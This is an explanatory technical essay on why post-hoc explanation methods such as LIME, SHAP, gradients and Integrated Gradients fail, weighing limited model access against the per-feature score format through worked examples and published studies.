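# Do LIME, SHAP and saliency maps fail because of limited access to the model or because they report per-feature scores?

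## Two accounts of why explanation methods fail

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of machine learning that tries to explain why a model gave a particular output. The model might take a loan applicant's income, debts and repayment history and return a probability of default, or take the pixels of a photograph and return a score for "dog". The rule that maps input to output comes from training on data, not from a programmer, and in a large neural network it consists of millions or billions of numbers. A post-hoc explanation method explains a trained model's outputs without changing the model.

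LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) are two widely used explanation methods. Both usually run the model on many altered versions of an input and record how the output changes. Saliency maps, a common choice for images, are usually computed from the network's internals and shown as a heat map over the picture. All three methods normally give the user one number per input feature.

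Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, trace the rise of these methods to 2016. That year, DARPA, the US military's research agency, had a programme that funded post-hoc techniques, and the European Union adopted the GDPR, a data protection law that some people read as granting a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Afroogh and colleagues cite critics who call the field "in trouble" or already "dead", and they would prefer researchers to verify what AI systems output rather than explain it after the fact.

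Researchers have documented many failures. Some saliency maps barely change when an experimenter replaces the network's learned weights with random ones. Researchers have also proved that a very common kind of score can leave readers no better off than guessing, even when it is computed exactly. People disagree about the cause of these failures.

One account is that LIME and SHAP miss what drives a model's output because they probe the model from outside. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) write in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that explanation methods limited to queries are "often unreliable", and that access to the internals "expands and strengthens the toolbox". The other account is that one score per feature leaves out too much about a complicated function, however well the scores are computed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) provide the main theoretical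 support for this view in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*.

The answer affects which tools will still work on models that nobody has designed yet. A gradient-based method needs a model that has gradients, as Galinkin (2022) notes in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* about SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an input. A tool that needs only inputs and outputs, such as LIME or SHAP, assumes nothing about how the model works inside, so it would still run on an unforeseen architecture. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, gives the ability to explain "future classifiers" as a reason for the design. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts the same independence among the strengths of query-only audits, though Casper and colleagues want auditors to have much more access.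 If LIME and SHAP fail because they lack access, there may be no way to make a tool both portable and reliable. If they fail because they report per-feature scores, a tool could stay portable and report something else.

### What a method can use, and what it reports

We can treat the model as a function f that takes an input x = (x₁, …, x_d) with d features and returns a number f(x), such as the probability of default.

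Black-box access means being able only to choose inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the ability to read the weights (the numbers fitted in training), the activations (the intermediate values the network computes on a given input) and the gradients (how fast the output changes as an input, weight or activation changes). Casper and colleagues also count the ability to retrain the model as white-box access, and they place a range of "grey-box" arrangements between the two. People also use "black box" more loosely, for any model that nobody understands. In that sense, a network can be a black box even to a developer who has all its weights.

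A feature attribution explains a prediction by giving each feature one number for its importance. The attribution format is the practice of summarizing a model's behaviour at an input in this way, whatever method computes the numbers. The format can be used with any level of access to the model. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) lists format and access as separate properties for sorting explanation methods. But LIME and SHAP usually combine black-box access with per-feature scores, so readers take a failure of either method as evidence for whichever account they already held.

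### How four methods get their scores

**LIME** fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single input. It begins by describing the input in parts that a person would recognize: the words of a text, or patches of similar pixels in an image. The method then switches random subsets of these parts off (a word disappears, a patch turns grey), queries f on each altered input z, and fits a linear function g to the answers. Altered inputs close to the original count for more. The fit minimizes

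Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z′ is the list of ones and zeros that records which parts are on, and π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) is a weight that shrinks as the distance D between z and the original x grows. The width σ sets how local "local" is. A cap on the number of non-zero coefficients keeps the result short, and those coefficients are the explanation. With 5,000 altered inputs, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop.

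Lists of per-feature scores can be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a prediction by a text classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which were left over from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The scores showed that the classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset.

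**SHAP** borrows a rule from cooperative game theory. The Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players by imagining that they join one at a time, crediting each with what the total gains on their arrival, and averaging over every possible order of joining. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat features as the players and the prediction as the winnings. Feature i receives

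φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) stands for the prediction when only the features in S are known. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Most models cannot take an input with pieces missing, so computing v(S) requires a convention for handling the missing features. The usual one fills them in from a baseline, the reference input or distribution of inputs against which a method measures a feature's contribution. The baseline might be a row of zeros, a black image or a sample of the training data. The alternative is to average the model's output over the cases that share the known values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states that the two conventions give the same Shapley values only when the features are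 statistically independent. A feature's SHAP score therefore depends on which convention is used.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, once that choice is fixed, Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores plus a base value must add up to the prediction, absent features must get zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. Exact computation quickly becomes slow because the number of subsets doubles with each feature. Their Kernel SHAP estimates the same values with a weighted linear fit like LIME's, but it takes the weights from the Shapley formula instead of from distance, and it only needs to query the model. Other versions, such as Deep SHAP, use the layered structure of a neural network to run faster, so the name SHAP refers to a quantity more than to a level of access.

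**The gradient** is the simplest of the four and needs no baseline. The score of feature i is ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes when only that feature changes very slightly from its current value. Neural-network software computes it exactly in one backward pass. Plotting these rates for every pixel gives a basic saliency map.

**Integrated Gradients** adds one. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, noticed that a gradient can be zero at an input even though the feature mattered on the way there. Their example is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat from then on. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although moving x from 0 to 2 accounts for the whole output. Their method walks in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and adds up the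 gradient along the way:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Approximating the integral in practice takes 20 to 300 gradient computations. The scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. SHAP also has this property, but when the baseline is a distribution, the average prediction over that distribution replaces f(x′).

### Where the methods part ways

The function f = 3x₁ − 2x₂ has the gradient (3, −2) everywhere. At the input (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline, Integrated Gradients averages that constant along the path between them and multiplies by a distance of 1 in each feature, which again gives (3, −2). For the same input and baseline, SHAP needs four queries: f(0, 0) = 0, f(1, 0) = 3, f(0, 1) = −2 and f(1, 1) = 1. Adding x₁ raises the output by 3 whether it comes first (from 0 to 3) or second (from −2 to 1), and the same calculation gives −2 for x₂. C-LIME,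 a version of LIME that makes small changes to continuous inputs instead of switching parts on and off, fits a linear function to data that are already linear, so it also recovers (3, −2).

The methods agree here partly because both inputs are 1. At (2, 1) the gradient and C-LIME still give (3, −2), while SHAP and Integrated Gradients give (6, −2). Han and colleagues derive the general pattern for linear models, in which some methods return the model's weights and others return the weights multiplied by the input. These results differ in their units. The weights give the effect per unit of each feature, while the products give the effect of moving each feature from the baseline to its input value, so anyone who knows the input can convert between them.

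No such conversion is available once f bends.

| Function and input (baseline zero) | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x₁ − 2x₂ at (1, 1) | (3, −2) | (3, −2) | (3, −2) |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (½, ½) |

The last row comes from Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients. The function returns the smaller of two numbers. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ all the credit, because x₁ is the smaller one all along the straight path. The Shapley rule splits the credit evenly, because neither feature raises the output on its own. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer.

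Limited access doesn't cause this disagreement, because both pairs of scores are exact and anyone can see the whole of f. But neither pair would let a reader work out the facts that matter about f at this input: raising x₂ does nothing, lowering x₂ does nothing until it drops below 1, and raising x₁ helps until it reaches 3. This is a toy example, so it offers little evidence of how often real models behave this way.

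### What each account predicts

Crossing the two kinds of access with the two kinds of output gives four combinations.

| Access | Output | Examples | If access is to blame | If format is to blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Score per feature | LIME, Kernel SHAP | Unreliable | Misleading |
| Black-box | Something else | Counterfactuals, small decision trees, direct tests | Unreliable | Better |
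| White-box | Score per feature | Gradient, Integrated Gradients | Reliable | Misleading |
| White-box | Something else | Probes, mechanistic interpretability | Reliable | Better |

A counterfactual explanation gives a nearby input that would have changed the decision. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a Mr. Smith, who would have got his loan if his income had been 10,000 euros higher. LIME can use a small decision tree as its explanation, because Ribeiro and colleagues define the method for any simple model g, including trees and rule lists, though they use linear functions in their experiments. A direct test queries the model on the change the user has in mind instead of summarizing the model's behavior.

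One white-box method is the probe, a small classifier that tests whether a network's activations encode a particular fact, such as the politics of a chat model's user. Another is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network by identifying its internal representations and computations.

On both accounts, LIME and Kernel SHAP should have problems and mechanistic work should do well. More failures of LIME therefore can't show which account is right, and neither can the success of a method that has white-box access and reports something richer than scores. The accounts make different predictions about the methods in the two middle rows. If limited access is the problem, exact scores computed with full access to the network should be reliable. If the per-feature format is the problem, those scores should still mislead, and other kinds of output obtained from queries alone should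 do better.

The third row is complicated, though, because gradients and Integrated Gradients need white-box access but describe only f, the relation between inputs and outputs, not how the network computes it. "Access is to blame" can mean that queries give imprecise scores which full access would correct. Exact scores that mislead would refute this reading. It can also mean that nobody can explain a model without knowing the computation inside it. Misleading gradients wouldn't refute this stronger claim, and testing it requires methods that describe the computation.

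The format account also has a weakness, because whether per-feature scores mislead depends on what the reader takes them to mean. A Shapley value is a correct answer to the question of how to divide f(x) minus the baseline prediction under certain rules. It misleads a reader who takes it to answer a different question, such as whether a higher income would have got the loan approved. Sarpong and Commey accordingly attribute much of the problem to unstated assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. That would be enough if users wanted to know how the difference is divided. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that users mostly want to know what happens when a feature changes, and cite a clinical-trial study in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect. Such readers could learn from a checklist which baseline the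 scores use, but their inference would still be unsafe.

The accounts can also both be partly right. Full access might improve scores without making them good, for example.

### Two further suspects

Some failures may come from a defect in a particular algorithm. DeepLIFT and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) both send the output back through a network layer by layer, with special rules for how each layer passes credit to the one below. Sundararajan and colleagues show that these rules can give different scores to two networks that return identical outputs on every input, so the methods lack a property they call implementation invariance. Guided backpropagation, a related method, can give a score of zero to a feature that changed the output.

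An explanation method satisfies implementation invariance if it gives the same attributions for any two networks that produce the same output on every input. Only a method that reads a network's internals can lack this property, because such networks are indistinguishable from outside. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), SHAP and SmoothGrad both satisfy it. So a saliency method that fails a test may do so because of its own propagation rules, in which case the failure is not evidence against white-box access or per-feature scores in general.

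The other possible cause is pointwise explanation, which means computing an explanation for a single input without claiming anything about the inputs around it. In the flat function above, the gradient of zero at x = 2 is correct, but it doesn't show that the output would start to fall once x dropped below 1. Han and colleagues prove a general version of this problem for methods that fit a simple model near an input. However well the model fits in one neighbourhood, there is another in which its error is at least as large as the worst-case error of the best simple model. That error can be large when no simple model matches the function.

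LIME, SHAP and saliency maps are pointwise, meaning they explain one input at a time, and they also report per-feature scores, so the two properties are easy to confuse. Counterfactuals have only the first property. The advice to Mr. Smith contains no scores, but it describes one decision about one man, and a reader can't tell from it whether the same raise would help his neighbour or whether a bigger one would help him more. If explaining one input at a time is the real fault, counterfactuals should mislead in much the same way as scores, and an explanation that states the range of inputs over which it holds should do better in any format.

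## LIME and SHAP: queries on inputs unlike the real data

Both accounts predict that LIME and Kernel SHAP will fail, so we can learn more from why they fail than from how often. For each failure, we can ask whether reading the model's weights would have prevented it, whether different queries would have, or whether neither would.

### Four steps from an input to its scores

Both methods alter the input, query the model on the altered copies, weight the answers and fit a linear function to them.

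LIME makes altered copies of the input by randomly choosing how many parts to keep and then which ones, so the average copy is missing about half of its words or image patches. Kernel SHAP keeps a subset of the features and fills in the rest from background rows, a sample of real data that serves as the baseline. Each value is realistic by itself, but the combination may not be. For example, a 19-year-old loan applicant can end up with thirty years of repayment history. Such an input is off-distribution, meaning unlike those the model receives in use.

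The model returns its exact output for every copy, so the query adds no error. But nobody trained or tested the model on impossible applicants, and *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for Shapley values, warns that the output at such points "holds little practical relevance". Bordt and colleagues point out that a classifier can also receive an innocuous explanation by behaving differently on altered inputs than on real ones. Explanations can diverge without any bad intent too. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest on the same diabetes data, and the two agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP scores differed at a point where both gave the same prediction. Some of that difference may come from how the models behave near real patients, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of unrealistic queries.

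The weighting step causes problems mainly for LIME. Its weight exp(−D²/σ²) falls quickly with distance D when the width σ is small, and *GLIME* (2023), which proposes a modified version of LIME, gives the default width for images as 0.25. At that width, a copy at distance 0.5 from the original has a weight of about 0.02, and one at distance 1 has a weight of about 0.0000001. Most copies lie far from the original, so the result of thousands of queries may depend on only a handful. *GLIME* traces much of LIME's instability to these tiny weights. Ribeiro and colleagues had instead expected weighting to make the method "fairly robust to sampling noise".

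A larger width gives steadier scores but also changes what they describe. Suppose f(x) = |x| and the input is 0.5. A narrow neighbourhood contains only the rising side of the function, so the fitted slope is 1. A very wide one contains almost as much of the falling side, so the slope is close to 0. Each line is the best fit for its own neighbourhood. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that a very non-linear function needs a narrow width, but a user who can't see the function doesn't know how non-linear it is. Researchers still disagree about how to choose the width.

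Kernel SHAP has no width. Lundberg and Lee prove that the linear fit returns Shapley values if a copy that keeps s of the d features gets the weight

(d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)]

where C(d, s) is the number of subsets of size s. With ten features, a copy that keeps one feature or nine has a weight of 0.1, while a copy that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014. Copies that keep almost nothing of the input therefore count as much as copies that keep almost all of it, which makes Kernel SHAP much less local than LIME.

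Ribeiro and colleagues warn that the final step can fail if f is highly nonlinear even close to the input, because there may then be no faithful linear explanation. The parts that LIME switches on and off can also be unsuitable for explaining the model. They give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No list of image patches can explain that label, because the tone is everywhere in the picture.

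Kernel SHAP's fit gives exact values for its chosen background rows if it covers every subset of features. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) reports that the standard software samples 2d + 2,048 subsets by default, where d is the number of features. This covers all 2,048 subsets of 11 features, but only about 3% of the 65,536 subsets of 16 features.

### How much the scores change between runs

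The altered copies are random, so two runs on the same model and input can give different explanations. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) trained a random forest of 500 trees on breast cancer data and ran LIME 100 times on one test case, with 1,000 altered copies per run. Each run selected five features, but only three appeared consistently, and the order of those three changed between runs.

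Zhou and colleagues' remedy is to draw more copies until the explanation stops changing. Each time the algorithm picks a feature, it compares the two leading candidates and draws more copies if the gap between them could easily be due to chance. The number of copies needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples it. If two features matter equally, no number is enough, so Zhou and colleagues recommend a cap. Drawing more copies also doesn't help a user choose the settings. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats LIME's sensitivity to sample size and width as a separate source of uncertainty from the randomness of the sampling.

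Kernel SHAP has a similar problem. *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) shows three runs with identical settings on one entry from a dry bean dataset. The four features reported as relevant differ between runs, which the paper attributes mostly to the random choice of subsets.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, tested SHAP on four datasets and five kinds of model. They kept the trained model and the input the same and ran SHAP five times, each time with a new sample of 100 background rows, a number common in SHAP's official tutorials. The top-ranked features changed substantially between runs, sometimes including the first, even when the model was confident. For one loan applicant whom a neural network confidently rejected, one run gave credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the main factors, while another gave savings, checking account status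 and credit history.

Three of these datasets have only eight or ten features, so Kernel SHAP's budget of 1,024 subsets covers every possible subset of features. The variation on those datasets must come from the choice of background rows.

More sampling reduces both kinds of noise. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) found that the variance of the scores is inversely proportional to the number of sampled subsets, and that sampling subsets in pairs makes it fall faster. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that larger background samples gave steadier scores and rankings, though it used only one dataset and one deep-learning model.

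The drawback is computing time. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on a single graphics processor to explain 9,000 loan records once, using 100 background rows and 1,024 subsets per record, or up to 920 million altered inputs. They also tried summarizing the background data by clustering similar rows. This made the scores steadier but not necessarily accurate, since they could differ sharply from the scores computed with all the training data.

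Access to the internals can remove the noise for some models. TreeExplainer, a version of SHAP for decision trees, uses the structure of the trees instead of random subsets. *The best way to select features?* (2020) notes that TreeExplainer's instability is always zero for a fixed random forest. But the ranking of features still changes when someone refits the forest on a different part of the data.

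### Two features that always agree

Some disagreements remain when there is no sampling noise at all. Suppose two thermometers hang side by side and always show the same temperature, measured in degrees above the average. Then x₁ always equals x₂, and both average zero. A model computes

f = x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂)

The bracket is zero for every real input, so the model gives the same predictions as using x₁ alone. The output at (1, 1) is 1 and the average output is 0, so SHAP divides a difference of 1 between the features.

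The division depends on how we fill in a missing feature. One option is to draw its value from the data regardless of the feature we keep. If we keep x₁ = 1, the missing x₂ averages 0 and the output averages 1 + 10(1 − 0) = 11. If we keep x₂ = 1, the missing x₁ averages 0 and the output averages 0 + 10(0 − 1) = −10. The other option is to account for the correlation. If either feature is 1, the other must be too, so the expected output is 1 whichever feature we keep.

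| Features we keep | Average output, features drawn independently | Average output, correlation respected |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 11 | 1 |
| x₂ only | −10 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With independent draws, adding x₁ raises the output by 11 whether it comes first (from 0 to 11) or second (from −10 to 1). Adding x₂ lowers it by 10 in either order, so the scores are (11, −10). If the draws keep the correlation, whichever feature comes first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives (0.5, 0.5). Both pairs add up to the total change in the output, 1, as SHAP scores must.

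Researchers call (11, −10) the marginal Shapley values and (0.5, 0.5) the conditional ones. Some papers say "interventional" and "observational" instead.

The model's weights are 11 and −10, and its gradient is also (11, −10). The conditional scores aren't in the weights, because they depend on the thermometers agreeing in the data. But the weights don't show which pair of scores a user wants. An engineer who worries that a thermometer will break needs (11, −10), which shows that the prediction would then change drastically. A scientist who wants to know how each reading relates to the outcome would find the same scores misleading. The −10 suggests that a warmer reading on the second thermometer goes with a lower prediction, when in the real data it always goes with a higher one.

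So the per-feature format contributes to this failure, but limited access doesn't cause it. Neither pair of scores conveys both facts the users need, but one sentence can: the prediction equals x₁ while the thermometers agree, but it rises by 11 per degree if x₁ moves alone.

The scores also depend on the choice of baseline. If the background rows come from warmer days, with an average of 0.5, the marginal scores at (1, 1) fall to (5.5, −5). Bordt and colleagues show a larger effect in an artificial dataset of two population groups. They explained the same model's prediction for one person twice, first with only that person's group as the reference data and then with everyone. The change moved almost all of the credit from one feature to the other.

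### Marginal or conditional scores

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional averages, but then treat the features as independent to simplify the computation. As a result, people use the name for both the conditional and the marginal version. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) says that recent releases of widely used software use the marginal version by default.

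Conditional scores can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used three of the ten features, but the conditional scores for the other seven were also non-zero. Someone checking whether a model uses a protected characteristic could wrongly conclude that it does.

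Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, see a possible use for this behaviour. Conditional scores can reveal when a model that excludes a sensitive feature still depends on it through correlated features.

Marginal scores, by contrast, never credit an unused feature, but they depend on unrealistic inputs. Sarpong and Commey report that critics of marginal scores in risk management object to the implausibly large values that highly correlated features can receive. The thermometer example shows the same effect, with scores of 11 and −10 for an output of 1. Users may not notice whether the inputs are realistic, though. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated several versions of SHAP and found the clearest to be one that draws every missing feature independently, although it produces even more impossible combinations than the usual marginal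 version.

Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the purpose, and they support this with two experiments. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by their scores, and replaced the top features one by one with their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result is partly built into the test, because in a linear model a feature's marginal score is its weight times its distance from the average, which is the change the test measures.

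The second experiment used gene activity from leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, so they knew which genes the scores should identify. When they fitted a model that tends to keep only one of several correlated genes, conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than marginal scores did. A different fitting method spread the weight among correlated genes within the model itself.

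Conditional scores also require knowing how the features vary together, which usually has to be estimated. The obvious estimate averages the model's output over the training rows that match the values we keep. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this can fail badly with continuous data. If nobody else has exactly the same income, age or debt as the applicant, any one of these values singles out the applicant, so all the features get the same score. Counting nearby values as matches helps, but then someone must decide how close they have to be.

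### A claimed limit on rankings of correlated features

The thermometer example also shows why explanations can change when someone retrains a model. A model that uses only x₁ and a model that uses only x₂ make the same predictions on all the real data, but their marginal scores at (1, 1) are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a theorem. They consider rankings of features by their overall importance to a model, and define three properties:

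- A ranking is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's importance scores do.
- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every retrained version of the model.
- It is complete if it decides every pair of features. (This is unrelated to completeness in the sense of scores that add up to the prediction.)

They claim that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, which here means in the same correlated group. The theorem assumes that for any two features in such a group, training can produce one model that gives the first a higher score and another that gives the second a higher score. A complete ranking must place one of the two features above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models, so the ranking is unfaithful to one of them.

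The assumption that the models disagree already contains most of the conclusion. Caraker and colleagues argue that this disagreement is unavoidable when training treats the features symmetrically, although they concede that one step of their argument is informal. They also report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

The preprint extends the theorem to conditional SHAP for features with equal effects and symmetric causal roles. The ranking becomes stable if the effects differ enough, but the preprint is inconsistent about how large the difference must be. For a correlation of 0.9 and an effect difference of 0.2, one table shows the ranking flipping 48% of the time and another shows no flips.

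The work is a May 2026 preprint by three independent researchers, and its title page names no journal or conference. The researchers checked their own proofs in Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, and in doing so found two inconsistencies in their original assumptions. The check is good evidence that the theorem follows from its premises, but it isn't peer review and can't show that real models satisfy those premises.

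Even if the theorem is right, a ranking of one particular model's features can still be faithful. A bank that wants to explain the model it uses can give up stability, while a researcher who wants a conclusion that holds after retraining can give up completeness. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties between features that the average can't separate.

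### What would cure each failure

| Failure | Would access to the internals cure it? | Would more or better-placed queries cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scores change between runs | For some models, such as random forests | Yes, at a cost |
| LIME's altered copies lie too far from the input | Yes, since a gradient needs no copies | Yes, by sampling closer |
| Kernel SHAP queries unrealistic inputs | No | Yes, with a good estimate of how features vary together |
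| Unclear how wide LIME's neighbourhood should be | No | No |
| Unclear which baseline to use | No | No |
| Unclear whether to use marginal or conditional scores | No | No |
| Rankings change after retraining | No | No |

Any problem in this table that access to the model's internals would fix could also be fixed by querying the model. For a fixed set of background rows, marginal Shapley values depend only on the model's outputs at a finite number of inputs, so they can be computed exactly with enough queries. Access still makes a large practical difference, because the number of feature subsets doubles with each added feature. An auditor who pays for each query, or whose model has hundreds of features, may never get close to the exact values without a method that reads the internals.

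Avoiding unrealistic queries depends more on having data than on having access to the model. A user needs to know which feature values occur together, and the model's weights don't contain a usable record of that. Replacing the unrealistic inputs with realistic ones also changes the scores from marginal to conditional, which the engineer with the thermometers wouldn't want.

The failures that neither remedy fixes mostly arise because people haven't settled what the scores should mean. Someone with full access to f(x) = |x| can see the bend at zero, but still has to decide whether an explanation at 0.5 should account for it. A lender could compute SHAP scores by comparing a rejected applicant with all applicants or only with successful ones. Both sets of scores could be exact and still give the applicant different reasons.

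## When query-based and gradient-based methods give the same scores

For a large family of methods, Han and colleagues show that gradients contain nothing about the model that LIME and SHAP miss, even though gradients come straight from the network. They prove that eight popular methods, four that query the model and four that use its gradients, all fit a linear function to the model around one input. The methods differ only in which altered inputs they use and in how they measure a bad fit.

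### Eight methods as one fitting problem

Han and colleagues call the shared procedure local function approximation. It picks the simple function g that best matches f, on average, over altered copies of the input x₀:

g* = argmin E[ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ], with g in G and ξ drawn from Z

The method chooses g* from G, a set of simple functions. For all eight methods, G contains only linear functions, and the coefficients of g* are the scores. The random noise ξ alters the input, and its distribution Z defines the neighbourhood. The loss ℓ measures the mismatch between f and g, and it must be zero only when they agree on every altered copy of the input (or, for the gradient-based methods, differ only by a constant).

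The query-based methods use squared error, (f − g)². The gradient-based methods use gradient matching, which squares the difference between the gradients of f and g. Because g is linear, its gradient is the same everywhere, and the single gradient with the smallest total squared distance to the gradients of f is their average. Minimizing this loss therefore gives the average gradient of f over the neighbourhood.

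This section introduces two of the eight methods. Occlusion sets one feature at a time to zero and records how much the output drops. Gradient × Input multiplies the output's slope with respect to each feature by that feature's value. The last column of the table gives each method's scores for f = x₁x₂ at the input (2, 3), with zero as the baseline for methods that need one.

| Method | Access | Altered copies | Loss | Scores for x₁x₂ at (2, 3) |
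|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Queries | Input plus Gaussian noise | Squared error | (3, 2) |
| SmoothGrad | Gradients | Input plus Gaussian noise | Gradient matching | (3, 2) |
| Gradient | Gradients | Input plus Gaussian noise that shrinks to nothing | Gradient matching | (3, 2) |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | Points on the line from zero to the input | Gradient matching | (3, 3) |
| Gradient × Input | Gradients | Points on that line, ever closer to the input | Gradient matching | (6, 6) |
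| LIME | Queries | Random features set to zero, weighted by distance | Squared error | From (3, 3) to (6, 6), depending on the width |
| Kernel SHAP | Queries | Random features set to zero, with Shapley weights | Squared error | (3, 3) |
| Occlusion | Queries | One feature set to zero | Squared error | (6, 6) |

(The LIME entry assumes that the fit has an intercept and no penalty, and that distance is the number of features switched off.)

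Knowing whether a method uses queries or gradients doesn't help predict its scores in this table. Occlusion gives the same scores as Gradient × Input, and Kernel SHAP gives the same scores as Integrated Gradients, although each pair has one query-based and one gradient-based method. Some of this agreement is specific to the function, since Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients give different scores for min(x₁, x₂).

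Han and colleagues found a similar grouping on real data. They trained linear models and small neural networks on 2,938 life-expectancy records with 20 features and on 9,871 applications for home-equity credit with 24 features. They explained 100 test cases with every method except C-LIME, once with a standard library and once with their own fitting procedure. The two versions of each method gave very similar scores. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient formed one cluster, while LIME, Kernel SHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input formed another. For linear regression, the first cluster's scores matched the model's weights and the second's matched the weights multiplied by the input, as their theory predicts.

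The networks had only eight nodes per layer, and on the credit data they were barely more accurate than logistic regression (75% against 74%). If the networks were close to linear, the methods would agree more on them than on a large image classifier.

### Why noisy queries and averaged gradients agree

C-LIME and SmoothGrad use the same neighbourhood, so any difference between them would have to come from using queries instead of gradients. Take f = x₁x₂ at (2, 3) again and add independent Gaussian noise e₁ and e₂, each with mean zero and variance σ². C-LIME queries the model at the noisy point and gets

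(2 + e₁)(3 + e₂) = 6 + 3e₁ + 2e₂ + e₁e₂

It then fits a linear function to many such outputs. The last term is uncorrelated with both e₁ and e₂, so with enough queries it doesn't affect the fitted slopes, which are 3 and 2. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over the same noisy points, where it equals (3 + e₂, 2 + e₁). The noise averages to zero, so the result is also (3, 2) for any σ.

Both pairs of scores also omit the interaction term e₁e₂, the part of f that makes the effect of x₁ depend on x₂.

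Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) prove the general result in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*. The slope that C-LIME fits for a feature is the covariance between that feature and the output, divided by σ². For Gaussian noise, this covariance equals σ² times the average gradient (Stein's lemma), so the slope equals the average gradient, which is SmoothGrad's score.

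In tests on neural networks trained on three datasets with 2, 11 and 15 features, the gap between the two methods' scores shrank as the number of noisy copies grew, and about 100 copies were enough to make the scores nearly equal. For any fixed number of copies, SmoothGrad's scores changed less between neighbouring inputs than the other method's did.

Agarwal and colleagues state their theorem for any function, but it fails for functions that jump. Suppose f is 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x, and the input is 0. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, so SmoothGrad returns 0, while C-LIME with σ = 1 gives a slope of about 0.4. The outputs of decision trees and random forests change only at such jumps, so queries are informative for these models even though gradients are useless.

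### What access to the gradient adds

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed implementation invariance because training can arrive at different weights for the same function, and they thought it undesirable for the scores to depend on which weights it happened to reach. They show how a method can fail the requirement with two small networks:

A = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

B = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

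If x₁ is at least 1, the expressions inside the outer ReLU are equal. If x₁ is below 1, neither expression is positive, so both networks return 0. Queries therefore cannot distinguish A from B. At (3, 1), with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks, but DeepLIFT's rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for A and (2, −1) for B.

The gradient avoids this problem because of the chain rule. Multiplying the slopes of successive layers gives the slope of the whole function, no matter how it is divided into layers. DeepLIFT replaces each slope with the change between the baseline and the input, and these larger steps don't generally combine the same way.

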